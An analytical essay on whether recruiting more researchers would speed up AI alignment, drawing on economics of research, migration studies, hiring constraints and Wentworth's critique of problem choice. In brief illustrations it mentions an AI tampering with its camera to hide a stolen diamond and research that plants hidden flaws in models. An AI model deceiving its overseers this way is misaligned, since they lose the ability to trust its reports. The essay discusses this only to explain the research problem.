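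## Does research speed up when more people join a field?

Thousands of people could sequence the human genome faster than a few dozen because they worked on different stretches of it side by side. Most research doesn't divide so neatly. A field that doubles its staff might go twice as fast, a little faster, or no faster at all. Economists who study innovation usually describe these possibilities with one formula, which they call a production function for ideas:

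rate of new ideas = δ · L^λ · A^φ

Here L is the number of researchers and A is the field's stock of ideas. The constant δ (delta) sets the general pace, so it is higher in a field with good instruments or easy problems. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how the pace changes as the field gains people, and φ (phi) determines how it changes as the field gains ideas.

### Crowding and used-up ideas

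λ measures how much faster a field works if people join it and nothing else changes. If λ is 1, twice the staff produce ideas twice as fast. It is below 1 if newcomers partly duplicate other people's work. Two teams may each spend a year on the same proof, for example, and the field then has one proof to show for two years of effort. If λ is 0.5, speed rises with the square root of the staff, so a field has to quadruple its staff to double its speed.

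| λ | Speed with twice the staff | With four times | With ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

λ also connects the marginal researcher to the average one. Under this formula the next person adds λ times as much as the average person, so with λ at 0.5 a newcomer is worth half the average. In a field of 1,000, that newcomer makes research 0.05% faster.

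φ describes how past discoveries affect present work. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, as when a better microscope speeds up all of biology. It is negative if early researchers took the easy discoveries and left the hard ones. With φ at −1, a field that has doubled its stock of ideas works at half its old speed unless it hires. Recruitment therefore has a delayed effect as well as an immediate one. Someone who joins this year and invents a good test for dishonest models makes next year's researchers faster, even if they never meet.

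Nobody has measured λ for alignment. It is hard to measure in any field because the number of researchers and the stock of ideas usually grow together. When output per person falls, it's hard to tell whether people are getting in each other's way or the problems have become harder. The formula may also be wrong. Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), quote the growth economist Charles Jones, who called it elegant but saw "little reason to believe that it is correct".

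Jones later helped produce the best-known evidence that research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues divided the rate of improvement in various industries and products by the number of researchers behind it. In case after case, this measure of productivity had fallen sharply while research effort had risen substantially. For example, keeping up Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip) took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as in the early 1970s.

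Dividing by the number of researchers assumes λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, then 18 times as many researchers do only about 4.2 times as much effective research. The problem has then become about four times harder, and crowding accounts for the rest of the fall.

Bloom and colleagues also found that growth continued because large increases in research effort made up for falling productivity. Chips kept improving at the same rate because the industry kept adding people. *Should-Read*, a short Equitable Growth commentary on the paper, questions whether difficulty should be measured against steady percentage growth. By that standard, going from a thousand transistors to two thousand is the same achievement as going from a billion to two billion. The 18-fold figure is a poor guide to how many alignment researchers are needed, because they have to solve a problem before a deadline rather than keep something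 growing at a fixed percentage.

### Work that has to happen in order

In the production function, any λ above zero lets a field go as fast as it likes by hiring enough people. Real projects often contain serial work, in which each step depends on the one before, and extra people can't shorten it. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl devised for computers with several processors, captures this. If people can divide a share p of the work among themselves, then n times the staff cut the total time to

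(1 − p) + p/n

of what it was. Suppose half the work divides, so p is 0.5, and the staff quadruples. The serial half still takes 0.5 of the original time and the other half now takes 0.125, which makes 0.625 in all, a speed-up of 1.6. If nine-tenths of the work divides, the same calculation gives 0.325, or a speed-up of about 3.1.

| Share of the work that people can divide | Speed-up with 4 times the staff | With 10 times | With 100 times | Limit |
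|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The last column is 1/(1 − p), the speed-up with unlimited staff. If a tenth of a field's work is serial, the field can never go more than ten times as fast, however much is spent on it. An economist who estimated λ from a small expansion of such a field would overestimate the benefit of a large one. The field behaves as if λ were about 0.8 when it quadruples, but below 0.5 when it grows a hundredfold.

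Amdahl's law still overestimates how much large teams speed up work, because it leaves out the time people spend coordinating. Fred Brooks, who managed software development at IBM, observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The people doing the work have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. Doubling a team from ten people to twenty raises the number of pairs who may need to talk to each other from 45 to 190.

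### Is alignment theory serial?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, thinks the most important part of the alignment problem is largely serial. *A note about differential technological development* (Soares, 2022) gives a simplified example in which aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can split 900 of these into separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, no matter how many people help.

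Forty perfectly organised people could finish all of this work in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and thirty-six on the short ones. Adding more people, even thousands, would save no time, because the long pieces would still take 25 years. If advanced AI were 26 years away and something brought it forward by two years, the long pieces would be unfinished when it arrived, even if all the short ones were done.

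Soares's rule of thumb is that work is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how present systems behave, since many people can make observations at once. Work that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds or goals has to be done more in sequence. He doubts that Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry could have happened without somebody retreating for years to rethink the subject. He also thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that the next generation learns enough from these concepts to see their flaws and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years won't be enough, however many people join.

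A reader of the post objected that these examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, which may be among the most serial human activities. Engineering often speeds up a great deal when a country puts many people on it, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet. Once somebody works out how to do it, even in principle, an enormous number of engineers could help, but until then they have nothing definite to build.

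Another reader questioned whether alignment needs a complete theory. Developers might need only methods that work on present systems, even if they can't fully explain why. They could use the systems they had aligned to help align slightly stronger ones, provided their methods were always good enough for the next system. This too would be partly serial, since nobody can test a method on a model that doesn't exist yet. But each round would last one generation of models, which is months to a year or two, rather than one generation of scientists.

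Most of the field works on questions that Soares would class as easier to divide. The conference count included 657 papers on interpretability but only 27 on the theory of goal-directed systems. If Soares is right, most of the field's growth has been in the areas where it helps least. However, one reader pointed out that some interpretability work may also be serial, because researchers first have to discover the right way to interpret a given kind of model.

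### Many people on separate paths

Even if the long pieces of work can't go faster, more people can still make it more likely that somebody finishes them, because much of the effort may be wasted. In his example, Soares supposes that only 10% of people do the short pieces properly, and only half the time, so twenty units of effort produce one unit of useful work. There is no reason to expect less waste in the long pieces, where nobody knows the right direction.

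Suppose each person who starts one of the four 25-year pieces has a one-in-twenty chance of completing it, independently of everyone else. With one person on each piece, the chance that all four get done is less than one in 100,000. With fifty people on each, or 200 in all, it is 73%. The work still takes 25 years, but it is far more likely to succeed.

A larger field may also finish sooner if some paths turn out to be shorter than others. Suppose every approach needs at least ten years, then has the same chance of success each year, and takes thirty years on average. One approach has a 22% chance of succeeding by year fifteen. With ten independent approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds by then is 92%. Before year ten, though, the chance is zero no matter how many approaches are tried.

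The argument for recruiting therefore depends heavily on this minimum time. If Soares's 25 years were accurate, and the leading companies were right to expect AI agents to build their own successors in 2027 or 2028, only a long delay in AI development could help, however many people were recruited. Recruitment can matter only if the serial part of the research is shorter than Soares supposes or the deadline is later than the companies expect. Someone deciding whether to join the field should mostly consider how much they would add in those cases.

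Extra people can also help a theorist without doing theory. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum discussion of Soares's argument, includes proposals to give researchers assistants, expert tutors on call, and someone to cook and mow the lawn. If a theorist spends a third of the working week on paperwork and on reading around an unfamiliar subject, removing all of that would cut fifteen years of work to ten. This would speed up even serial work, but a theorist needs only a few such helpers.

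A participant with experience of academia raised a harder problem, estimating that two competent researchers have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a way of looking at a new problem and getting on well enough to make each other more productive. This would explain why the first ten or so new alignment researchers hadn't produced a successful partnership. It is also an argument for a bigger field. Ten people make 45 pairs, which would average at most a quarter of a match, while a hundred people make 4,950 pairs, which would average about 5 to 25 matches. However, the odds are one person's guess, and well-matched researchers would still have to find each other.

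### Newcomers who compete for fixed posts

It is hard to tell from history whether adding researchers speeds up a field, because promising fields attract researchers. Fields that grow would therefore tend to make more progress even if the added researchers contributed nothing. To separate the two effects, economists look for natural experiments, in which events unrelated to the research change the number of researchers.

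The collapse of the Soviet Union brought an influx of mathematicians to the United States. For decades the Soviet state had kept its mathematicians apart from the West, and the two groups had specialised in different subjects. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. After the collapse, more than 1,000 of them emigrated, and 336 settled in the United States. The 336 were exceptionally productive, publishing an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with about 7 for the 29,392 Americans already in the field.

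Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American's earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialities. They then compared the Americans who suddenly had Soviet colleagues and rivals with those whose subjects few of the newcomers worked on. They used publication records up to 1991 to predict how many papers each group would publish per year between 1992 and 1999, and compared the predictions with the actual numbers.

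| Group | Predicted papers per year | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (top quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (bottom quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

The most exposed Americans published about a thousand fewer papers a year than expected, and the total did not rise. Soviet mathematicians did bring useful knowledge. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might help before a Soviet visitor showed him a body of relevant work. But the number of full-time mathematicians with doctorates employed by doctoral departments barely grew, from 6,008 in 1990–91 to 6,147 four years later, so when a department hired an émigré, someone else usually missed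 out on a job. Unemployment among new American PhDs in mathematics reached 12% in 1991. Many of the Americans who lost out moved to weaker institutions or stopped publishing.

The study's long-run figures are much less discouraging. Over the period to 2008, Borjas and Doran predicted 7,548 papers a year without the influx and counted 7,831 with it, including 433 by émigrés. The Americans published only 149 fewer papers a year than predicted, which is within the margin of error. The data are compatible with the émigrés having added nearly all their papers to the total, or none of them. A firmer answer was unlikely because the émigrés enlarged the American profession by only 1.5%, or 2.65% when weighted by earlier citations, while the prediction of total output has a standard error of about 2%.

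They estimate that an American mathematician whose work overlapped perfectly with Soviet mathematics would have lost about 2.2 papers over 17 years, a third of the average output, relative to one with no overlap. But hardly anyone's work overlapped that much. Among Americans who supervised doctoral students, the average overlap was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies a loss of about 0.2 papers.

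### Newcomers who open up new work

Nearly sixty years earlier, a much smaller group of refugees had a much larger effect. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered Jewish civil servants, including university professors, dismissed. Of 535 chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those went to work in the United States. In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) compared 60 of the Patent Office's technology classes in which the émigrés held American patents with 106 in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

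The émigrés might have chosen subjects that were about to flourish. To account for this, Moser and colleagues used the subjects dismissed chemists had worked in before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with an American career in mind. This method gave an increase of 71%. The larger figure suggests that the émigrés had ended up in less promising subjects than they would have liked, which fits the history. The chemical company DuPont, for instance, rejected the eminent biochemist Carl Neuberg because he "looked" too Jewish. However, the estimates were less solid under some methods, and shrank most when the economists allowed for trends that had already begun in each class.

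The émigrés' own patents were too few to explain a rise of this size. They held 157 between 1920 and 1970, in a data set of nearly 1.4 million. The increase came from Americans who were new to these subjects, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before. Americans who already worked in the subjects did not become more productive. Some of the newcomers may have come from outside chemistry and would otherwise have invented something else, so the gain to American invention as a whole was probably smaller than the gain to these subjects.

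In both studies, the arrival of brilliant colleagues did not make the average established researcher in the affected subjects more productive, so the findings on this group are more alike than the headline results suggest. The studies differ in whether there was room for more people. A mathematics department with ten posts has nine left after it hires a Russian, and a journal prints a limited number of pages. The Patent Office doesn't cap the number of patents it grants, and a chemical company can employ more chemists if their inventions make money. Moser and colleagues suggest that the mathematicians competed for journal space and other resources that could not expand in the short run.

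The studies also cover different people. Borjas and Doran's totals include only émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990. If Soviet ideas drew young people into American mathematics, as German ideas drew inventors into chemistry, the totals leave out their papers. Borjas and Doran examined doctoral students separately. Students with a Soviet supervisor published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than others, but only about 3% of students had one, and losses among the students of the most exposed Americans outweighed the gain.

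### Fields too large for anyone to read

Even with plenty of jobs, researchers can absorb only so much new work. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, published between 1960 and 2014. They found that when researchers publish many papers in a subject each year, the same works remain central. New papers have difficulty getting read or cited unless they build on established ones, and few overturn existing work.

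The proposed mechanism is overload. According to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), scientists facing a flood of papers judge each one by how it relates to work they already know. New ideas that arrive too quickly keep each other from getting noticed. If this is right, doubling the number of researchers in a field could make them less likely to notice the paper they most need.

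Chu and Evans's evidence consists of correlations, and they concede in their supplementary information that the passage of time might explain them. A young field may try many directions until it finds a good one, and then grow because it has found it. In that case, its classics would remain the most cited because they deserve to be, and the field's size would be a result of its success. Physics Today's *It's all too much* raises the possibility that averaging over a subject as broad as applied physics could produce misleading correlations. Citations also measure attention rather than truth, so a settled list of classics doesn't prove that a field has stopped learning.

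Alignment is still a small field by this standard. The 90 million papers average nearly 7,000 per subject per year, compared with 999 safety papers at the leading machine-learning conferences so far in 2026. But safety papers have been doubling every year, and at that rate they would pass 7,000 in about three years. Many more appear as preprints and blog posts. These conferences had nine safety papers in 2019, so a researcher could read most of them, but researchers now have to choose which ones to read.

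### Which of these does alignment resemble?

The number of alignment researchers isn't close to fixed, and in this respect the field resembles chemistry in the 1930s more than mathematics in the 1990s. Conference papers on safety come increasingly from people outside the dedicated safety organisations, much as patents in the émigrés' subjects came from Americans new to those subjects. Anyone can post a result online without displacing somebody else's. Particular organisations may still run short of posts and supervisors, and then a new recruit displaces another candidate, as happened in mathematics departments.

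The newcomers themselves are less comparable. The émigrés were accomplished scientists who brought knowledge that Americans lacked. A complexity theorist who starts working on the rules of AI debate resembles them, and perhaps so does a cognitive scientist who studies how human judges make mistakes. A graduate of an eight-week introductory course does not, because they know a little less about everything than the people already in the field. The two migrations are therefore evidence for recruiting experts from other fields, but only weak evidence for adding beginners.

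None of the studies measured whether a field solved its central problems, which is what matters most for alignment. In a count of papers, one that settles a central question counts the same as one that nobody reads, and a thousand patents don't show that chemists solved any particular problem. According to *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, the best ways to grow a new field also remain unclear.

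The delay in chemistry is the least encouraging part of the comparison. American chemists who had patented jointly with the émigrés became active in the émigrés' subjects mainly after 1940, at least seven years after the first dismissals, and kept patenting through the 1950s. Moser and colleagues attribute this to the natural delay in passing knowledge from professors to their collaborators. With the same delay, an expert who moved into alignment in late 2026 would begin to speed up the people around them in about 2033.

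## Can the field put more people to good use?

New alignment researchers need a mentor, a paid position, usually computing power, and someone else to handle contracts and payroll. When one of these is scarce, recruiting more people mostly means more people waiting for it.

### Many applicants and empty places

Most new researchers start with a fellowship, spending a few months on a project under a mentor. About 2,000 to 2,500 people will likely graduate from fellowships in 2026, which is about twice the size of the whole technical workforce, even by higher estimates.

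Fellowships in the field are hard to get into. An estimate from spring 2026 put the acceptance rate at many of them below 3%, but it relied on unpublished research, and the rates programmes have disclosed are somewhat higher. MATS accepted 4.3% of people who began an application for summer 2025, and about 7% of people who completed every stage. Three years earlier it had accepted 33%. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 14 fellows from 240 applications, or about 6%. Low rates exaggerate how many people the field turns away, because the same people apply to several programmes. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten fellowships has a 26% chance of getting into at least one, if the decisions are independent.

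Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, and jobs in the field also go unfilled. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Yet posts stay empty for months, and some employers would rather have a vacancy than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the professionals came forward after reading an earlier article about the field's hiring, so people with a grievance may be overrepresented.

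### Too few people to supervise

John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 to find out what held hiring back. Supervision was a major constraint for technical organisations. A senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the guidance drops, so employers with money to spend still reject anyone who would need much help. BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes the same preference among more than ten hiring managers for people who could lead work independently. Some of Teichman's interviewees thought even a three-month fellowship was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

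These are impressions from people MATS chose, and MATS has an interest in the answer because it trains researchers for these employers. Its own figures also show that plenty of people are willing to guide a ten-week project. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors, with 115 people applying to be mentors, and MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for the following winter. But MATS may not think the applicants it rejected are good enough, and supervising an employee all year is a bigger commitment.

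Training more supervisors takes time. Suppose each senior researcher trains one junior at a time, and each junior needs four years to become a supervisor. The number of supervisors then doubles every four years, or grows by 19% a year, close to McAleese's figure of 21% for the technical workforce. With two juniors each, it would grow by 32% a year. Either rate would produce a large field by 2040. But if AI agents build their own successors in 2027 or 2028, as the leading companies expect, nobody who starts training now will be supervising by then.

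Employers also expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. AI tools were taking over some of it, and experienced engineers were much better at noticing when those tools produced bad code. MATS has not formally checked the accuracy of the predictions in its previous hiring report, by yams, Jones and colleagues.

Some of the people the field most lacks do little research. Research managers help scientists plan and finish projects, and don't need to be outstanding scientists themselves. A good head of operations can make it possible to hire several more researchers, but few candidates are both experienced and committed to the field's aims. The evidence for this shortage comes mainly from a few interviews and unpublished data. Grantmakers are also scarce. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker, counts only 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. They give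 away hundreds of millions of dollars a year but still pass over promising projects because they don't have time to examine them.

### When a newcomer takes somebody else's place

Careers advisers use "replaceability" to mean the chance that somebody else would have done the job. It matters most when the number of jobs is fixed. Teichman found that some large employers could have used more people but had reached internal limits on headcount.

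Suppose an organization limits its alignment team to ten posts. A newcomer whose research is worth 10 units a year wins the last post over an applicant whose research would be worth 9, so the team gains 1 unit. If the losing applicant finds other alignment work worth 4 units, the field gains 5, because it gets 10 + 4 units instead of 9.

A non-profit that can grow gains much more from the same newcomer. Suppose it has money, a supervisor with free time, and a policy of hiring everyone who is good enough. The newcomer adds 10 units of research, and the non-profit loses only the research that the supervisor gives up to help them. If that is 2 units, the non-profit gains 8, and it also hires the applicant who would add 9.

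Many organisations can afford another salary but have nobody to supervise a new hire. If an organisation can supervise only three juniors, a fourth displaces one of them, just as if the number of posts were fixed. Someone who needs no supervision adds the full 10 units. Someone who gives up their own research to supervise may add more. If they make room for three juniors worth 5 units each, the field gains 15, provided those juniors would otherwise have found no useful work in it.

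A newcomer can get some idea of how much they would add from how competitive a post is. One hiring manager interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to move forward immediately. The runner-up for such a post is probably almost as good as the winner, so one more qualified applicant adds very little. But when an employer has searched for months and found nobody, nearly everything a suitable newcomer produces is work that would not have been done otherwise. "Hundreds of people apply for every job" and "the field is desperate for people" can therefore both be true.

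### Hiring engineers from consultancies

If supervisors are scarce and money isn't, the field could hire experienced engineers instead of training beginners. With funding from Coefficient Giving, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues looked for such people in consulting firms (*How much technical talent is there?*, 2026). They screened 2,121 organisations and found 403 that appeared to offer machine-learning consulting, employing about 3.27 million people. From LinkedIn profiles, they estimated that 1,121 of these employees were capable of technical machine-learning research (80% confidence interval 252 to 3,165). If all of them could move into alignment, they would roughly double its technical workforce.

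Picking out one suitable person in 2,900 from online CVs is error-prone. On profiles that two people had rated by hand, the method identified 79% of the suitable candidates but also accepted 7.4% of the unsuitable ones. Among 3.27 million people, a 7.4% error rate would produce about 240,000 false matches, so the estimate of 1,121 depends heavily on how well the researchers corrected for it. The method can also miss people. It found only 9 research staff among 2,000 employees at Anthropic, which the researchers call implausibly low.

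Their work trial is better evidence, though it was small. They approached 97 firms, including 57 from outside the group of 403, and received 20 applications. Eight firms then spent three days on a realistic task in July and August 2025. The firms had to extend a method for making a model forget particular data and build it into existing testing code. Three scored above 90%, two did well enough for a conditional recommendation, and three failed. AI agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made 16 attempts and never scored above 40%, but the comparison is out of date because both models are now more than a year old.

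Good engineers can evidently be hired. Among the firms that charged for the trial, rates ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, or $90,000 to $700,000 for 2,000 hours. But even the very capable firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to choose the research direction and specify the results. Consultants can therefore relieve a shortage of engineers, but each contract also takes up some of a senior researcher's time.

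### People and computing power

A well-supervised researcher may still lack the chips to run an experiment. MATS (2026) offers its autumn fellows a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, gives its fellows a stipend of $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for computing, according to its *Astra Fellowship*. A funder who counts only stipends will therefore underestimate the cost of adding researchers by more than half.

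People and computing power can sometimes replace each other. With plenty of chips, a team can run every version of an experiment instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. With few, a careful researcher may get the same answer from a much smaller model. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with formulas such as

output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is the number of researchers and C is computing power, each measured as a multiple of its present level. The exponent ρ (rho) is 1 if the two are perfect substitutes, and falls as it becomes harder to replace one with the other. If ρ is −1 and the number of researchers doubles while computing power stays the same, output rises to 1/(¼ + ½), or 1.33 times its present level.

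| How well people can replace computing power | Output with twice the people | With ten times | With unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly (ρ = 1) | 1.5 | 5.5 | No limit |
| Fairly well (ρ close to 0) | 1.4 | 3.2 | No limit |
| Poorly (ρ = −1) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Not at all (ρ = −∞) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Different kinds of alignment work belong in different rows of the table. A mathematician proving a theorem about AI debate needs almost no computing power, so the table's limits hardly apply. A team that trains models with hidden flaws and then tries to find the flaws belongs near the bottom, because it needs both chips to produce the models and people to choose the flaws and interpret the results. If such a team doubles its staff but has a fixed amount of computing power, each person gets half as much.

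Inside an AI company, that budget competes with the rest of the business. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts by giving 50% of its computing power to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk, so computing power used for it early does more good than the same share used late. In the main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and ends in catastrophe with 75% probability. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that probability to 51%, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%.

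The company could also take the computing power from capabilities research. That would delay more dangerous systems and give safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but customers would wait longer for better models. In Gan's main scenario, the company gives up less by taking computing power from customers only if they would receive more than 63.5% of its total once the race to build the most capable system was over.

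Gan presents these numbers as consequences of assumed risks, not as forecasts. The model divides computing power rather than people, so it doesn't estimate how much one more researcher would add. It allows for safety progress that needs no dedicated computing power, most obviously from theorists working on paper, and extra chips achieve less when there is more of this progress. For experimental work at the companies, managers could do more by raising safety's share of computing power above 5% than by hiring more people to use the same share.

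### Moving staff inside a company

Companies can also do more safety work without hiring anyone. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. If the engineers stayed for three months on average, they contributed a little under 40 person-years.

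Those engineers were not doing alignment research. Stopping thieves from copying a model makes the company safer, but it doesn't make the model more likely to do what its users intend. A second transfer included some alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following, including some senior technical leaders. He did not break the total down, so the number going to alignment could be small.

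The second group alone is about as large as a MATS cohort, and its members already have jobs, access to the largest models, and years of experience with the company's systems. Teichman's interviews suggest that this experience is hard to get elsewhere. Building a safety method into a commercial model means reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and outsiders can't practise that. The companies mostly fill these jobs with their own engineers.

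The amount of effort that goes into this kind of work depends mainly on what a company's managers prioritise, so one more outside applicant changes little. A newcomer is more likely to add something by working on questions the companies neglect, or on independent testing, which a company can't provide by reassigning its own employees.

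## Do newcomers work on the problems that decide the outcome?

Newcomers who are free to choose their own questions may not pick ones that matter. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks most don't, and that the way the field trains and pays people makes this predictable. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares alignment researchers to the drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that the field would agree on good methods and then move much faster. By December 2024 he had given up that hope, because most researchers had gathered around easy problems rather than ones that might decide whether humanity survives.

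### Easy problems keep their researchers

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a place on a training programme or a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it has when people can't check it. The usual example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. If the camera shows a diamond, either the diamond is there or the AI has tampered with the camera, and the owner wants to find out from the AI which is true. Bob works on debate, the method that UK AISI's team has been dividing into separate questions.

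After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. If she had stayed, her funders would have noticed that she had produced nothing. Bob stays because he feels he is making progress and has a few small results to show a funder, though Wentworth doesn't think they help with any problem that is likely to be decisive. Nobody in this story is lazy or dishonest, but funders can easily see whether Bob has made progress on something and can hardly measure how his work affects humanity's chances.

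Suppose 100 people join the field, half of them working on hard problems and half on easy ones. Each year 60% of the first group give up, compared with 20% of the second. After three years, about 3 people are left on the hard problems and 26 on the easy ones. If 200 people had joined, about 6 would be left on the hard problems. Recruitment is inefficient in this example, since it takes about thirty recruits to get one lasting researcher on a hard problem, but it still adds such researchers. To show that recruitment is useless, Wentworth needs to show either that the few who stay can't make progress or that the many people on easy problems get in their way, and he believes both.

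He thinks companies select ideas in a similar way. He imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to build human-level AI and also needs a safety strategy. The executive consults two respected thinkers. One believes alignment is very difficult and can't be combined with racing, while the other's views could, on a generous reading, allow it. The executive adopts the second thinker's views as company policy, in a version even more favorable to racing. Those views may still be correct, but their popularity inside the company isn't evidence that they are.

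Wentworth says he isn't trying to prove that most researchers have chosen the wrong problems. He assumes they have, refers doubters to other essays, and concedes that under his model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His argument therefore explains how a field could go wrong without anyone noticing, but it can't show that this one has. He would predict the small number of conference papers on the theory of goal-directed systems, but there would also be few papers if most researchers had sensibly avoided a subject in which nobody was making progress.

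A hostile review of the essay, written about a year later, makes that second case. The reviewer thinks much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is correct prioritisation. If one problem is ten times as important as another, but a year's work on it is a hundred times less likely to achieve anything, the less important problem is the better choice. This reply is sound as long as the easier problem has some importance. Wentworth thinks Bob's has almost none, in which case even a much higher chance of success wouldn't make it worth choosing.

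The same reviewer cites the AI researcher Leo Gao's observation that in many fields most work is predictably poor, partly because of bad incentives, and a few people do good work anyway. Alignment may therefore be no worse than other sciences, and if a small share of research produces most of the value, the poor work hardly matters. But the few good people have to stay in the field long enough to do their work. A physics professor with a permanent post can spend five years on a question without publishing, but someone on a three-month alignment grant can't, so alignment may lose more of its good researchers than physics does.

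### Turning away from the hard part

Funding can't be the whole explanation, because Wentworth sees newcomers abandon hard problems before any funder has judged them. His third character, Carol, also studies how to make a model report what it knows. She notices that if an AI can tamper with its sensors, some failures will leave no trace, so researchers can't find and fix them or train the model on accurate feedback. She wonders whether a solution could work without trustworthy sensors. In Wentworth's view, this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier within seconds.

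Carol finds reasons for her choice afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, that partial progress is still useful, or that her work is meant for near-term AI systems, which will solve the harder problem themselves. Most often, according to Wentworth, she doesn't think about it at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. Arguing doesn't help, because someone talked out of one reason will find another.

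This is a recognisable description of how people behave, but it is hard to test. Scientists often simplify problems for good reasons, and a physicist who ignores air resistance in a first calculation isn't flinching from anything. Wentworth can tell good simplifications from bad ones only by his own judgement of which problems matter. Another reviewer found much of the essay insightful but doubted that researchers need to face the central problem directly. The reviewer thought that people can do great alignment work by following their curiosity and taste if these are well developed, and that a field may do better by aiming at deep scientific understanding than by aiming to solve a given problem.

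### Would better recruits help?

Wentworth mostly blames recruitment. He writes that for several years people had mainly entered alignment through effective altruism clubs at universities, which attracted fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks such people lack the technical background to see a way into the hardest problems. In his view, people at roughly the level of a physics postdoc often see one straight away, and then have no reason to give up on those problems. People can reach that level without a doctorate, as Wentworth himself has only an undergraduate degree, and he doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning usually gives people comparable skill. He has tried to train newcomers to that standard and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

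Wentworth's evidence is mainly his own experience, including the people he met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. Also, a researcher who sees how to start on a problem may still fail to solve it. The hostile reviewer says he is wrong about the technical backgrounds of people on the MATS fellowship, and that researchers connected with ILIAD disagree with each other about his essay.

The essay's account of who joins also matters less now. Most of the recent growth in safety papers came from researchers with no visible link to the dedicated safety organisations, and few of them can have entered through a student club. This weakens Wentworth's complaint about recruitment but not his argument about selection. A doctoral student who needs several conference papers to graduate has even more reason than Bob to choose a problem that yields results within months.

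Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was more pessimistic about hiring talent from other fields. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that money and credentials don't produce useful alignment work, because brilliant people from other fields don't know where the real difficulties are, and neither they nor the people paying them can tell good work from bad.

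If he is right, Wentworth's physicists would run into trouble as well. A funder who can't judge alignment research would have to choose physicists by their degrees and publications, then renew grants based on results. The physicists who applied familiar mathematics to a convenient question would look best. The work of the chemists who fled Nazi Germany was easier to judge, because a chemical company could test whether a new compound worked.

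Wentworth wants new recruits to form a community mostly separate from the existing field, so their colleagues encourage work on the hard problems. That might protect Alice from giving up too early. But a small community of theorists would also reward whatever its members found impressive, and without experiments they could spend years on an elegant idea that has nothing to do with real AI systems.

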